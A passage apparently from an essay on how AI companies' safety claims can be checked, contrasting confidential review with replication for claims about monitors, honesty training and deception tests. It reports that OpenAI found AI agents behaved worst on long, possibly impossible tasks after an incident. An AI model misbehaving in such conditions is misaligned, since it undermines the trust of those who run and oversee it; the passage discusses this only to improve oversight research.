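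Confidential checking can therefore replace replication when the claim concerns one company's conduct, such as whether it fixed a monitor or followed its own rules. It is a poor substitute when the claim is general, such as that a training method makes models honest or that a test reliably detects deception. Other developers would want to rely on such a claim for different models, and one reviewer's approval can't show whether it will hold for those models. METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence on misalignment concerned general questions like these as well as the company's own monitoring.

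A company can often publish enough for others to test its general claim while keeping its most sensitive details private. Researchers could then try the method on models that anyone can download, which are some months behind the best but capable enough for many experiments. They wouldn't learn exactly how the company's own model behaves, but they might find that the method fails on other models.

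After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. This finding matters to anyone who runs AI agents, but Forlini noted that the report didn't include the instructions OpenAI had given them. Without those instructions, a laboratory that runs a similar experiment and sees its agents behave well can't tell whether the model or the wording made the difference.
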